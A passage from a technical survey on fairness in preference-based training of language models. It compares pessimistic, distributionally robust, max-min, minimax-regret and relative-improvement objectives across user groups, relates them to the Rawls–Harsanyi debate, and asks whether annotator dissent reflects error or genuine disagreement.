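Pessimism lets the two groups nearly veto the majority's favourite, but it does almost nothing to help their own favourite win. The winner is an answer that nobody likes much. If the signs were reversed, the two groups' favourite would score 0.84.

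The result also depends on whether the minimum comes before or after averaging over answers. Coste and colleagues take it separately for each answer, whereas MaxMin-RLHF first averages each group's reward over everything the policy writes. Suppose one group values A at 1 and B at 0, another values A at 0 and B at 1, and both value a third answer, C, at 0.4. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference model, taking the minimum for each answer makes C the best choice. The max-min policy instead writes A half the time and B the other half, which gives both groups an average of 0.5. A developer who puts group reward models into standard ensemble software would get the first result, perhaps while expecting the second.

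### Regret optimisation and the average user

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) starts from a model of disagreement in which each user $u$ has a personal reward function $r_u$ and the population has a distribution $P$ over such functions. The paper's ambiguity set contains all the distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward model.

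The disagreement disappears in the next step. They judge a policy by its average reward over all users, and an average depends on $P$ only through the mean reward

$$\bar r_P(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the set of populations can be replaced by the set of mean rewards within a distance $\delta$ of the learned reward. An answer worth 1 to nine users and 0 to the tenth has the same mean as an answer worth 0.9 to all ten, so the method treats the two answers the same. It protects against an error in the estimated average but not against a bad result for particular users.

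Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises the policy's reward under the reward function that makes that reward lowest. Wang and colleagues' new step is to minimise worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best obtainable under the same reward function. Suppose the learned reward puts A ahead of B by 1 and an adversary can change the rewards by a total of 2. Under DRO, the policy gives each answer half the time, because it loses most when the adversary lowers the reward of an answer it gives often. Under regret optimisation, it gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, so the estimated ranking still has some influence. The 25% protects against error in the estimated average. It would be the same whether every user slightly preferred A or a large minority strongly preferred B, as long as the average difference was the same.

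The practical algorithm gives a bonus to answers that score well but that the model seldom writes, and lets the adversary do more as the model moves away from its starting point. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. They compared the method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The table shows the highest gold reward that each method reached, measured as an improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs:

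| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret optimisation, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret optimisation, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

DRO did worse than training with no protection, which supports the claim that it is too cautious. The simpler version of regret optimisation beat DRO but not PPO or GRPO, so regret optimisation needs the refinements to beat those two. The ensembles also did worse than PPO, unlike in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

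As before, "gold" means a separate reward model, which agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs. One evaluator gave each answer a single score, so the experiment can't show how the method would treat users who disagree.

### Does pessimism cost small groups more?

If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, a group that supplied 100 comparisons receives a penalty three times as large as one that supplied 900, because $\sqrt{900/100} = 3$. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

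Suppose the larger group's favourite answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.1, and the smaller group's favourite has an estimated reward of 1.1 and a penalty of 0.3. Without pessimism, and with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both equally often, the trained model favours the second answer by 2.7 to 1. With pessimism, the rewards become 0.9 and 0.8, and the model favours the first answer by the same ratio. The smaller group's answer becomes the less likely one because fewer people like its members were asked, even though the available evidence slightly favoured it.

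This inference depends on the two groups having labeled different answers, because the penalty applies to answers rather than to people. If both groups judged the same answers, the reward model would pool all 1,000 labels and the penalty would be small for everyone. The smaller group's preferences might still lose, but because the larger group gave more labels. The penalty is most likely to disadvantage a group that prefers answers that are rare in the rest of the data, such as answers in its own dialect.

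The factor of three also depends on how a method measures uncertainty. Suppose annotators compared A with a standard answer 900 times and B with the same standard answer 100 times. The uncertainty about B's advantage over the standard answer is three times the uncertainty about A's. But Ahmed and colleagues measure each reward relative to the average of all three answers, and under their formula B's penalty is only about 1.7 times A's. A seed ensemble might give B no extra penalty if its members all make the same mistake about a rare kind of answer.

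Pessimism could even help a small group under a max-min rule. If developers trained a reward model for each group and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty, the small group would appear worse off than it is, and the rule would give it more weight.

A direct test would keep a group's preferences fixed, vary how many comparisons the group supplied, and measure how well the final model served the group with and without pessimism. No published study appears to have done this.

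The closest evidence concerns models that predict human judgments without pessimism. *Are you sure?* (2025) found that most content moderation models were least uncertain on content annotated by men and most uncertain on content annotated by non-white people. If reward models show the same pattern, a penalty for uncertainty would fall unevenly across these groups. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) compared methods that predict each annotator's labels. One performed poorly for the quarter of annotators who had contributed the fewest labels, but another performed much more evenly across annotators. A better design can therefore reduce the disadvantage of having few labels.

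### Mixed evidence on dialect and opinion

Reward models treat groups differently even without a pessimistic penalty. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested. The most accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and equal treatment need not conflict.

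In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that is rare in preference datasets. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of answers, from mainstream English into African American Language, keeping the meaning and the preferred answer the same. Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The models also gave the translated answers lower scores. Mire and colleagues suggest that the shortage of such text in the training data is a plausible but partial explanation.

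The results were different for text that people had written. On 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly social media posts and their mainstream equivalents, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version and nine preferred the African American one. Some of the bias in the first test may therefore come from the unnatural wording of machine translation. But the second test used posts without prompts, while reward models normally score responses to prompts.

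Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a similarly unstable pattern in ten newer reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard English and in African American English. Eight models showed a significant difference, but its direction varied with the task. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning, though these effects were all small. Words found only in the African American English texts scored higher on their own than words found only in the standard English texts. Because the dialect varied only in the question, a score difference that was the same for every answer would cancel out when a language model learns which answer to give.

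Comparing reward models with opinion surveys gives a more consistent ranking of groups, but a shortage of data doesn't clearly explain it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most with people from the South and people with less formal education, and adding instructions to the prompt did not remove the differences. If agreement depended only on a group's share of the labels, these groups would have to be well represented among annotators. The study didn't measure how many comparisons each group contributed, so it can't show whether they were.

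## Which populations do worst-case objectives favour?

A model may fit a group badly because it has too few labels from that group or because the group's members disagree with each other. Disagreement keeps the group's loss high, so a worst-group objective may favour a group that it can't help over one that it could.

### A divided group and a united one

Suppose two groups have compared answers A and B, and the model must fit a single probability $p$ that people prefer A. Group N splits evenly, so its loss is lowest at $p = 0.50$, where it equals $\log 2$, or 0.693. In group C, 90% prefer A, and the loss can fall to 0.325, at $p = 0.90$. The two losses are

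$$L_N(p) = -0.5\log p - 0.5\log(1-p), \qquad L_C(p) = -0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.50$, both groups have a loss of 0.693. A higher $p$ lowers C's loss but raises N's, which makes N the worst-off group, so the worst-group loss is lowest at $p = 0.50$. All the weight is then on N, and C's preference has no effect, however large C is.

A minimax regret objective instead minimises the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss the model could reach for that group alone. N's regret is $L_N(p) - 0.693$, and C's is $L_C(p) - 0.325$. They are equal when

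$$0.4\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.715$. The table compares the objectives:

| Objective | Fitted probability of A | Loss of N | Loss of C | Regret of N | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Average loss, groups of equal size | 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.441 | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Worst-group regret | 0.715 | 0.795 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
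| Average loss, C supplies 90% of the labels | 0.86 | 1.058 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.007 |

Judged by regret, the worst-group loss neglects C about as badly as the average loss neglects N when C supplies 90% of the labels.

The difference between 0.50 and 0.70 also affects which answers people get. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, a model with a fit of 0.50 writes each answer half the time, while one with a fit of 0.70 almost always writes A. Always writing A gives 90% of group C the answer they prefer, compared with 50% under the even mixture. For group N the figure is 50% either way. The worst-group loss therefore makes C worse off, and N gains only a more accurate prediction of its disagreement.

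This conflict arises because the model must fit both groups with one probability. If the prompt names the group, as in group-robust DPO, the model can fit 0.50 for N and 0.90 for C.

### Measuring each group against its own best

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, analyse the same problem in linear regression, where group $k$ has the loss

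$$\|\theta - \beta_k\|^2_{\Sigma_k} + \sigma_k^2.$$

Here $\theta$ contains the shared model's coefficients, $\beta_k$ contains the coefficients that suit group $k$ best, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how the group's inputs vary. The last term, $\sigma_k^2$, is the error that remains even with the best coefficients. The worst-group loss includes this term, but regret does not. If the term is large enough for one group, minimising the worst-group loss gives that group's own best coefficients, however poorly they fit the other groups.

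In simulations with 100 groups, the two objectives had the same solution when all groups were equally noisy. As the differences in noise grew, the worst-group solution moved towards the noisiest groups, and its largest regret on new groups rose substantially.

The evidence from real records is weaker. Mo and colleagues predicted how long transplanted kidneys would last, using data on 41,799 patients from 100 transplant centres. On the original data, the methods had similar worst-case regret, and ordinary training on the pooled data did slightly better than the others. Minimax regret did better only after the researchers altered the data from one centre. When they added noise to that centre's outcomes, regret rose much faster under worst-group training than under the other methods. The test also judged every method by regret, which only the minimax regret method was designed to minimise.

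Two papers criticise worst-case loss for favouring populations whose outcomes are hard to predict. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2026), Zhang, Huang and Imai combine medical or social experiments from several sites. They find that minimising the worst-case loss tends to fit the noisier populations too closely. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), Konti, Tschand and colleagues study patients who have had different medical tests. If a group's tests reveal little about the outcome, its loss stays high under any model, so extra weight on that group is wasted.

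Konti and colleagues train on the worst group's excess loss, or regret. Their method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods. However, it also helps groups learn from one another's data, so training on regret may not explain the whole improvement.

### What regret assumes in turn

To calculate regret, a developer has to know the lowest loss each group could reach. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on part of each group's data and testing them on the rest. If the estimate is too high, the developer will underestimate the group's regret and give the group too little weight. The researchers therefore subtract a margin for uncertainty from the estimate, and the margin is larger for groups with less data.

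Suppose a small group agrees on what it wants but has supplied only 100 labels. A model trained on those labels alone may do no better than chance, with a loss of 0.693. Without a margin, the group would look like group N, whose members really are split, and the objective would give it little weight because it seemed to have nothing to gain. With a generous margin, the objective may instead give too much weight to a small group that really is divided, because that group appears to have a lot to gain.

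Regret also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Group N's labels would be the same whether its members were individually undecided or half always chose A and the other half always chose B. If the developer makes each half its own group, the best loss for each is zero, so their regrets at $p = 0.50$ are 0.693 each, larger than C's 0.368. Any other value of $p$ would increase the regret of one half, so minimax regret also gives 0.50, instead of the 0.715 it gives when N is a single group.

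Group size doesn't matter under minimax regret either. Mo and colleagues show that in linear regression with similar inputs for every group, the solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid containing all the groups' best coefficients. A single unusual group can move that centre, and adding more typical groups doesn't move it back. If the preference example had 99 groups like C and one small group in which 90% prefer B, minimax regret would give 0.50, the same as with one group of each kind. Minimax regret tends to favour groups whose preferences are clear and far from everyone else's, whereas worst-group loss tends to favour groups that are hard to predict.

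The last assumption is that a unit of loss or reward means the same for every group. Regret subtracts one reward from another, which cancels the unknown constant in each group's rewards but not their scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who choose more consistently appear to have larger reward differences, so a careful group can appear to care more than a careless one with the same tastes.

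### Equal shares of the possible improvement

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on the scale. They start from a baseline model $b$ and ask what fraction of the possible improvement each group gets:

$$s_g(f) = \frac{L_g(b) - L_g(f)}{L_g(b) - L_g^{\min}}.$$

$L_g$ is the loss of group $g$, and $L_g^{\min}$ is the lowest loss that any available model reaches for that group. The rule chooses the model that makes the lowest value of $L_g^{\min}/L_g$ across groups as high as possible. Multiplying all of a group's losses by ten leaves its fraction unchanged, so a group can't gain weight by exaggerating all its losses in the same proportion.

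Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Using age could reduce loss about ten times as much for the non-white group as for the white group. Minimax regret gave the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement but made predictions for the white group worse than the baseline (−74%). Their own rule gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. They also found that in 26% of 400 combinations of state, group division and predictor, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

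The rule corresponds to a solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining problems, in which people must agree on one outcome or fall back on a default. For two groups, it is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- No other model would help one group without hurting the other.
- Swapping the groups' names doesn't change the result.
- Changing the scale of either group's losses doesn't change the result.
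- If more models become available and the other group's best result stays the same, a group never ends up worse off.

Under Han and colleagues' rule, no group does worse than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models. Minimax regret doesn't guarantee this, as the white workers' result shows. But Han and colleagues don't claim their rule is always best. A developer who thinks losses are comparable between groups has less reason to want the third condition.

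The rule can cause problems when a group is divided. If the baseline gives A a probability of 0.50 and group N is evenly split, N can't improve on the baseline, so its fraction has a denominator of zero and the rule is undefined. If 52% of N prefer A, the rule is defined, but N's possible improvement is only 0.0008, compared with 0.368 for C. The rule then fits a probability of about 0.54 for A, which gives each group only around 16% of its possible improvement. Moving further towards C's preference would eliminate N's small gain. Minimax regret would fit about 0.72.

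The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.70 and N is evenly split, any change would hurt one of the groups, so the rule keeps 0.70. A developer who uses the existing language model as the baseline therefore preserves whatever balance between the groups that model already has.

An objective that ignores scale also ignores how much people care. Suppose answer A is worth 10 to the first group and nothing to the second, answer B is worth 0.1 to the second group and nothing to the first, and the baseline is a refusal that neither group values. Under relative improvement, the model gives each answer half the time. Under minimax regret, it gives A 99% of the time, which seems more sensible if the numbers are reliable, but also rewards the first group if it has exaggerated.

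### Who ends up in the worst-off group?

Without group labels, a worst-case objective favours whichever examples the model fits badly. These may not come from people who have faced discrimination, even if someone chose the objective to protect such people. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the minority implied by the worst case may differ from groups known to have suffered historical and social bias. Partly for this reason, they consider their method unsuitable for loans, admissions and criminal justice. In preference data, the implied minority might consist of specialists with unusual questions, or people who like jokes that others find irritating. The model may serve some of these people badly even though they aren't disadvantaged in any other way.

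Naming the groups in advance can direct protection to people with a stronger claim to it, but group averages can hide individuals who are even worse off. Suppose that in a group of 100, 90 people have a loss of 0.1 each and the other ten have a loss of 4 each, so the average is 0.49. If everyone in another group has a loss of 0.6, a worst-case objective would give that group all the weight, although the ten people in the first group are each worse off than anyone in it.

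Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give an example that shows why looking only at individuals isn't enough either. Three people from group A and three from group B earn the following hourly wages:

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Lowest wage | Lowest group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | €10, €30, €50 | €20, €40, €60 | €10 | €30 |
| Divided | €40, €50, €60 | €10, €20, €30 | €10 | €20 |

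A rule based only on the lowest wage ranks the two arrangements equally. But in the divided arrangement, everyone in group B earns less than everyone in group A, although the groups in the example have similar talents and motivation. Hertweck and colleagues argue that someone who cares about the worst-off should prefer the mixed arrangement, which a worst-group rule also ranks higher.

They suggest measuring the average result for the worst-off 5% of people, so that one outlier doesn't determine the result, and then checking whether some groups are overrepresented among them. This would find the ten people hidden in the first example if each had supplied enough labels. With one label per annotator, though, the worst-off 5% are the people whose single choices the model fits worst, and some of those choices will be mistakes.

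### Large losses for many and small gains for few

Even if a developer has identified the worst-off group correctly, helping it may leave others much worse off. Suppose one policy gives the worst-off group an average reward of 0.30 and everyone else 0.90, while another gives the worst-off group 0.31 and everyone else 0.35. A max-min rule selects the second policy. If the worst-off group is 1% of the population, this raises its average reward by 0.01 but lowers the population's average from 0.89 to 0.35.

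Philosophers and economists have argued about such cases since long before preference learning. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, a situation he called the original position. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities in wealth and position only if they benefit the worst-off.

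In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) defended maximin without assuming that people are extremely risk-averse. He argued that people in the original position must be able to keep their agreement whatever place they turn out to have. Maximising average utility may require the worst-off to accept less throughout their lives so that people who already have more can gain even more, and Rawls thought this was too much to ask. He also argued that it is easier to tell which policies help the least advantaged than to work out which ones maximise the average.

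Hashimoto and colleagues borrow a related argument from Rawls, that minorities will support an arrangement that serves their interests. In the online services they studied, minorities support a service by continuing to use it.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the idea of an original position but thought people in it would choose differently. If you have an equal chance of becoming any of $k$ people, your expected utility is

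$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i,$$

which is the average utility of the population. A rational person would therefore choose the society with the highest average. Harsanyi's view still leaves room for helping the poor, because an extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against max-min with the example of someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Because the plane might crash, max-min recommends the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is medicine for only one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's difference principle seems to favour the patient with cancer.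 Harsanyi concluded that Rawls's theory discriminates against the needs of anyone who is fortunate in some way, including those in good health.

In the medical example, the worst-off patient gets the medicine despite having less to gain from it, just as group N, which has nothing to gain, gets all the weight and group C gets none. Minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss would give the medicine to the healthier patient, so a developer who makes that switch has accepted part of Harsanyi's objection.

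Between the two views lies prioritarianism, which gives extra but limited weight to the worst-off. For two groups, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, express it as maximising

$$k\,U_{\text{worst-off}} + U_{\text{better-off}}, \qquad k > 1,$$

where $U$ is a group's average utility and $k$ is now a weight. With the two policies above, the choice changes only when $k$ exceeds 55. Max-min corresponds to an infinite $k$. A developer who would refuse to take 0.55 from each member of one group to give 0.01 to each member of another doesn't really want a max-min rule, although a weight of two or three might be attractive.

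### Where an ambiguity set departs from Rawls

Rawls warned that max-min as a standard of fairness and max-min as a rule for decisions under uncertainty are "two very different things". The Chicago flight example is an objection to the decision rule, while the medical example concerns fairness. An ambiguity set containing every mixture of groups can serve either purpose, because the worst mixture always consists only of the worst-off group.

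A developer can work out which purpose they have by imagining that they knew the mixture of users. Suppose usage records show conclusively that the worst-off group will make up 1% of users. If the developer was worried about not knowing the mixture, they should shrink the set of possible mixtures to the one in the records, which turns the objective into an average weighted by each group's share. If they wanted to be fair to the group, the records give them no reason to change the objective.

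Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the original disagreement was also about more than decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out of the original position to represent ideals such as autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi includes equal probabilities to represent an impersonal concern for everyone. On this reading, estimating the mixture of users more accurately can't settle how much weight a small group deserves.

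Even as a standard of fairness, a worst-group objective is narrower than Rawls's principle. Rawls was concerned with a society's main institutions and people's prospects over a whole life, including their income, opportunities and rights. The worst-off group in preference training is the one with the highest loss on one set of comparisons, and its members may be rich and powerful. Rawls also said max-min was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Training a language model for a billion people may be closer to designing an institution than to treating a patient, but training a tool for one company's staff probably isn't.

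The difference principle was also only one part of Rawls's theory. Hertweck and colleagues point out that fair equality of opportunity takes priority over it, whereas a worst-group objective has no such prior condition. But Rawls illustrated the principle with the average expectations of social classes and a "representative" worst-off person, so using group averages is closer to his approach than the objection about hidden individuals might suggest.

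### Does max-min avoid making everyone worse off?

One argument for max-min is that it doesn't make people worse off for the sake of equality alone. Many standard measures of fairness require equal results for different groups, and a developer can satisfy them by making the better-served group worse off. Philosophers call this criticism of equality the levelling-down objection. Suppose one policy gives two groups scores of 0.40 and 0.90, and another gives both 0.30. Strict equality favours the second policy, although both groups do worse under it, while max-min favours the first because the worst-off group gets 0.40 instead of 0.30. Baumann and colleagues explain that max-min allows inequality when the worst-off group benefits.

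In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

Max-min rules out a policy that makes the worst-off worse off, but it can permit losses for others that help no one. If the aim is to maximise the share of people who get the answer they prefer, group N's share is 50% whatever the model writes. Max-min therefore ranks two policies equally: always writing A, which satisfies 90% of C, and writing each answer half the time, which satisfies 50%. Han and colleagues describe a refinement called leximin that breaks such ties by doing the best it can for the worst-off group, then for the next worst-off, and so on. Under leximin, the model would always write A here.

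Leximin doesn't help if the developer applies it to the prediction losses of N and C, because N's loss is lowest only at 0.50, which leaves no tie to break. The model then writes A and B equally often, so fewer people in C get the answer they prefer, and the number in N who do doesn't rise. Judged by the answers people receive, this is levelling down, even though the objective is a max-min rule.

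Hertweck and colleagues argue against strict equality with an example that also shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40 units. Equal shares give everyone four units, so everyone dies. Maximising the smallest share of food has the same result. If the measure is survival, somebody dies under every distribution, so max-min ranks saving eight people and saving none equally, while leximin ranks saving eight higher.

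## Can the data show whether dissent is error or a real difference?

A developer deciding whether to correct dissent or protect it needs to know why people dissented. The usual dataset, with one anonymous label per pair, doesn't contain that information, however large it is.

### Three populations with the same vote

A nine-to-one vote for A over B can come from a population in which everyone prefers A but one label in ten is a random error, or from one in which 10% of people sincerely prefer B. It can also come from a population in which 80% prefer A and 20% have no preference. The labelling software requires a choice, so those 20% guess, and half of their guesses are B.

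If each label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the three datasets follow exactly the same distribution. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out everything that such a vote leaves open. They count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and define three quantities for each comparison:

- $\mu$ is the average response.
- $\tau$, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people in their own average responses.
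- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that express no preference.

Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

In a nine-to-one vote, $\mu$ is 0.8, so up to 20% of responses could be guesses, and $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to $0.36 - \alpha$. If two populations consistent with this vote need different treatment, any rule that relies on the anonymous labels will be wrong for at least one of them at least half the time.

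Ordinary preference training minimises an average loss over the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without information about the annotators, no estimator of this kind can reliably recover how much people differ in their rewards, whichever loss it uses and even with unlimited data.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions separate the three populations:

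| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Responses of "no preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 10% random slips | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 10% always prefer B | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% have no preference and guess | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two percentages in each row is always $\tau/2$. Repeated questions therefore measure persistent disagreement, and a "no preference" option measures how often people have no preference to report. In their simulations, the right response to a comparison was either to correct errors, to personalise or to ask further questions. A rule that used only anonymous labels chose the right response about as well as chance. Only a rule that used both repeated questions and the "no preference" option reliably identified when each response was right.

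When dissent is either all error or all real difference, repeating a comparison with a few people is usually enough to tell which. If 16 people answered the nine-to-one comparison twice, at least one would change their answer about 96% of the time if the dissent came from random slips, and none would if it came from a stable minority. Real populations have a mixture of both, which is harder to measure, so developers would probably have to pool similar comparisons.

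The calculation also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their preference. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes a mistake look like a real preference.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that two populations can give the same results on any fixed number of repeats, even perfect ones, and still differ in which answer has the higher average reward. Repeats show how often people choose B, but the average reward also depends on how strongly a few of them may feel.

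### What other records can rule out

Researchers can test whether errors are equally common across pairs by collecting several labels for each pair. With ten labels per pair and a 10% chance of error on each label, about 35% of pairs would be unanimous and only about 1% would have four or more dissenters. A constant error rate therefore can't explain data in which many pairs are unanimous and many others split evenly. But if each pair goes to a fresh random sample of people, a 10% minority that dissents on every topic would produce the same pattern as random errors.

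Knowing who gave each label would make it possible to detect that minority. Suppose ten people each label 100 pairs, and 100 of the 1,000 labels dissent. If people slip independently, each should dissent about ten times. If one person dissents 100 times and the others never do, independent slips can't be the cause. Annotator-reliability models use the same evidence but treat the dissenter as unreliable.

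| Extra information | What it can rule out | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair | One error rate for every comparison | Random slips and a minority that dissents on everything |
| Annotator identities | Slips spread evenly over annotators | A sincere minority, an attacker and someone who misread the instructions |
| Repeat labels | A stable preference, if the answers keep changing | The same three, if the answers stay the same |
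| Strength ratings | A near-tie, if the dissenter reports a strong preference | Strong feeling, exaggeration and a confident mistake |
| Written reasons | A misreading or factual error, if the reason is sound | A real reason and one the annotator made up afterwards |

None of these records covers people who were never asked. Demographic details can show that a group is missing, but not what its members would have chosen.

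The type of question also helps show whether a disagreement is an error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. If two people count the name "Susan" in a document and disagree, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may be reporting their views accurately, though some errors will remain. Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement on subjective tasks. They describe a study of television violence whose detailed guidelines led annotators to agree well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

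### Clues from the training losses

Collecting new labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of error in how well a model fits the existing labels. Most of this work concerns classification, where each example is supposed to have one right label.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 training records were gone. On the remaining records, worst-case training became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, worst-case training became unstable again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

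Their method, DORO, therefore discards a chosen share of the highest-loss examples in each batch and applies worst-case reweighting to the rest. With a share of 10%, it would discard the tenth annotator's label before the reweighting could increase its weight. This works only if errors have higher loss than the labels of any minority that deserves protection, and if the discarded share is no larger than the share of errors.

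The COMPAS experiment shows that wrong labels are enough to cause instability, but not that the 1,000 records were wrong. Some defendants reoffend when the rest of their record suggests they won't, so a correct record can also have a high loss. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove sound examples and keep bad ones.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead assumes that a simple function can pick out real minorities but not mislabelled examples. Its adversary can raise the weight only of groups that such a function can pick out, such as birds photographed against an unusual background. In preference data, this adversary could give more weight to dissent about religion, but not to labelling mistakes scattered over every topic.

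Preference data can violate both halves of the assumption. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer answer, their errors share a simple feature, and the adversary may protect these annotators as if they were a neglected group. People with an unusual sense of humour may share no simple feature, in which case the adversary does not protect them.

Errors can also be concentrated within a minority, for example if speakers of one language receive badly translated answers. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that this pattern substantially weakened even an earlier method designed for noisy labels. Their own method compares the training data with a small reference set that has clean labels and known groups, instead of using the loss. For a question of taste, though, someone would first have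 to decide whose labels count as clean.

### Do errors and minorities behave differently during training?

Tracking each example's loss over time may also help distinguish error from a real difference. Wang, Faza and colleagues (*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026) argue that examples from a minority keep a consistently high loss because the model has seen few like them, whereas the losses of mislabelled examples are erratic. If so, a method that repeatedly selects high-loss examples would mostly select those from the minority.

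They offer this to explain a result about images. They flipped 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and trained several networks on the highest-loss examples in each batch. These networks recognised unfamiliar kinds of image better than networks that gave extra weight to random examples. The experiment did not follow the losses of a known minority, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

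Other evidence suggests that errors can also have consistently high losses. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, and scored each example by how strongly the model favoured the assigned label over its closest rival, averaged over training. Under ordinary training, the scores of clean and corrupted examples overlapped moderately. They separated much better under a loss function that stops the model from learning from low-confidence examples, and the corrupted examples then had consistently poor scores. Sincere dissent to which the model assigns low probability might score just as poorly, because the model would stop learning from it too.

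In preference data, a mistaken choice of answer B and a sincere one produce the same training example, with the same prompt, answers and label. If the rest of the data are also the same, the loss on that example is identical at every step of training. Changes in the loss can therefore show only whether other labels support the choice. They may help identify a minority whose dissent follows a pattern the model can learn, but they can't distinguish one person's sincere dissent from a slip, or a sincere minority from annotators who all misread the instructions in the same way.

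### What a consistency filter removes

The most direct evidence about annotators comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who looked for cases where one person judged the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries, they found 44 cases where someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences people had constructed on the spot.

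Those percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent. PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, is a better source for how often inconsistency occurs. On prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The test covers only three pairs of prompts, and an annotator may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

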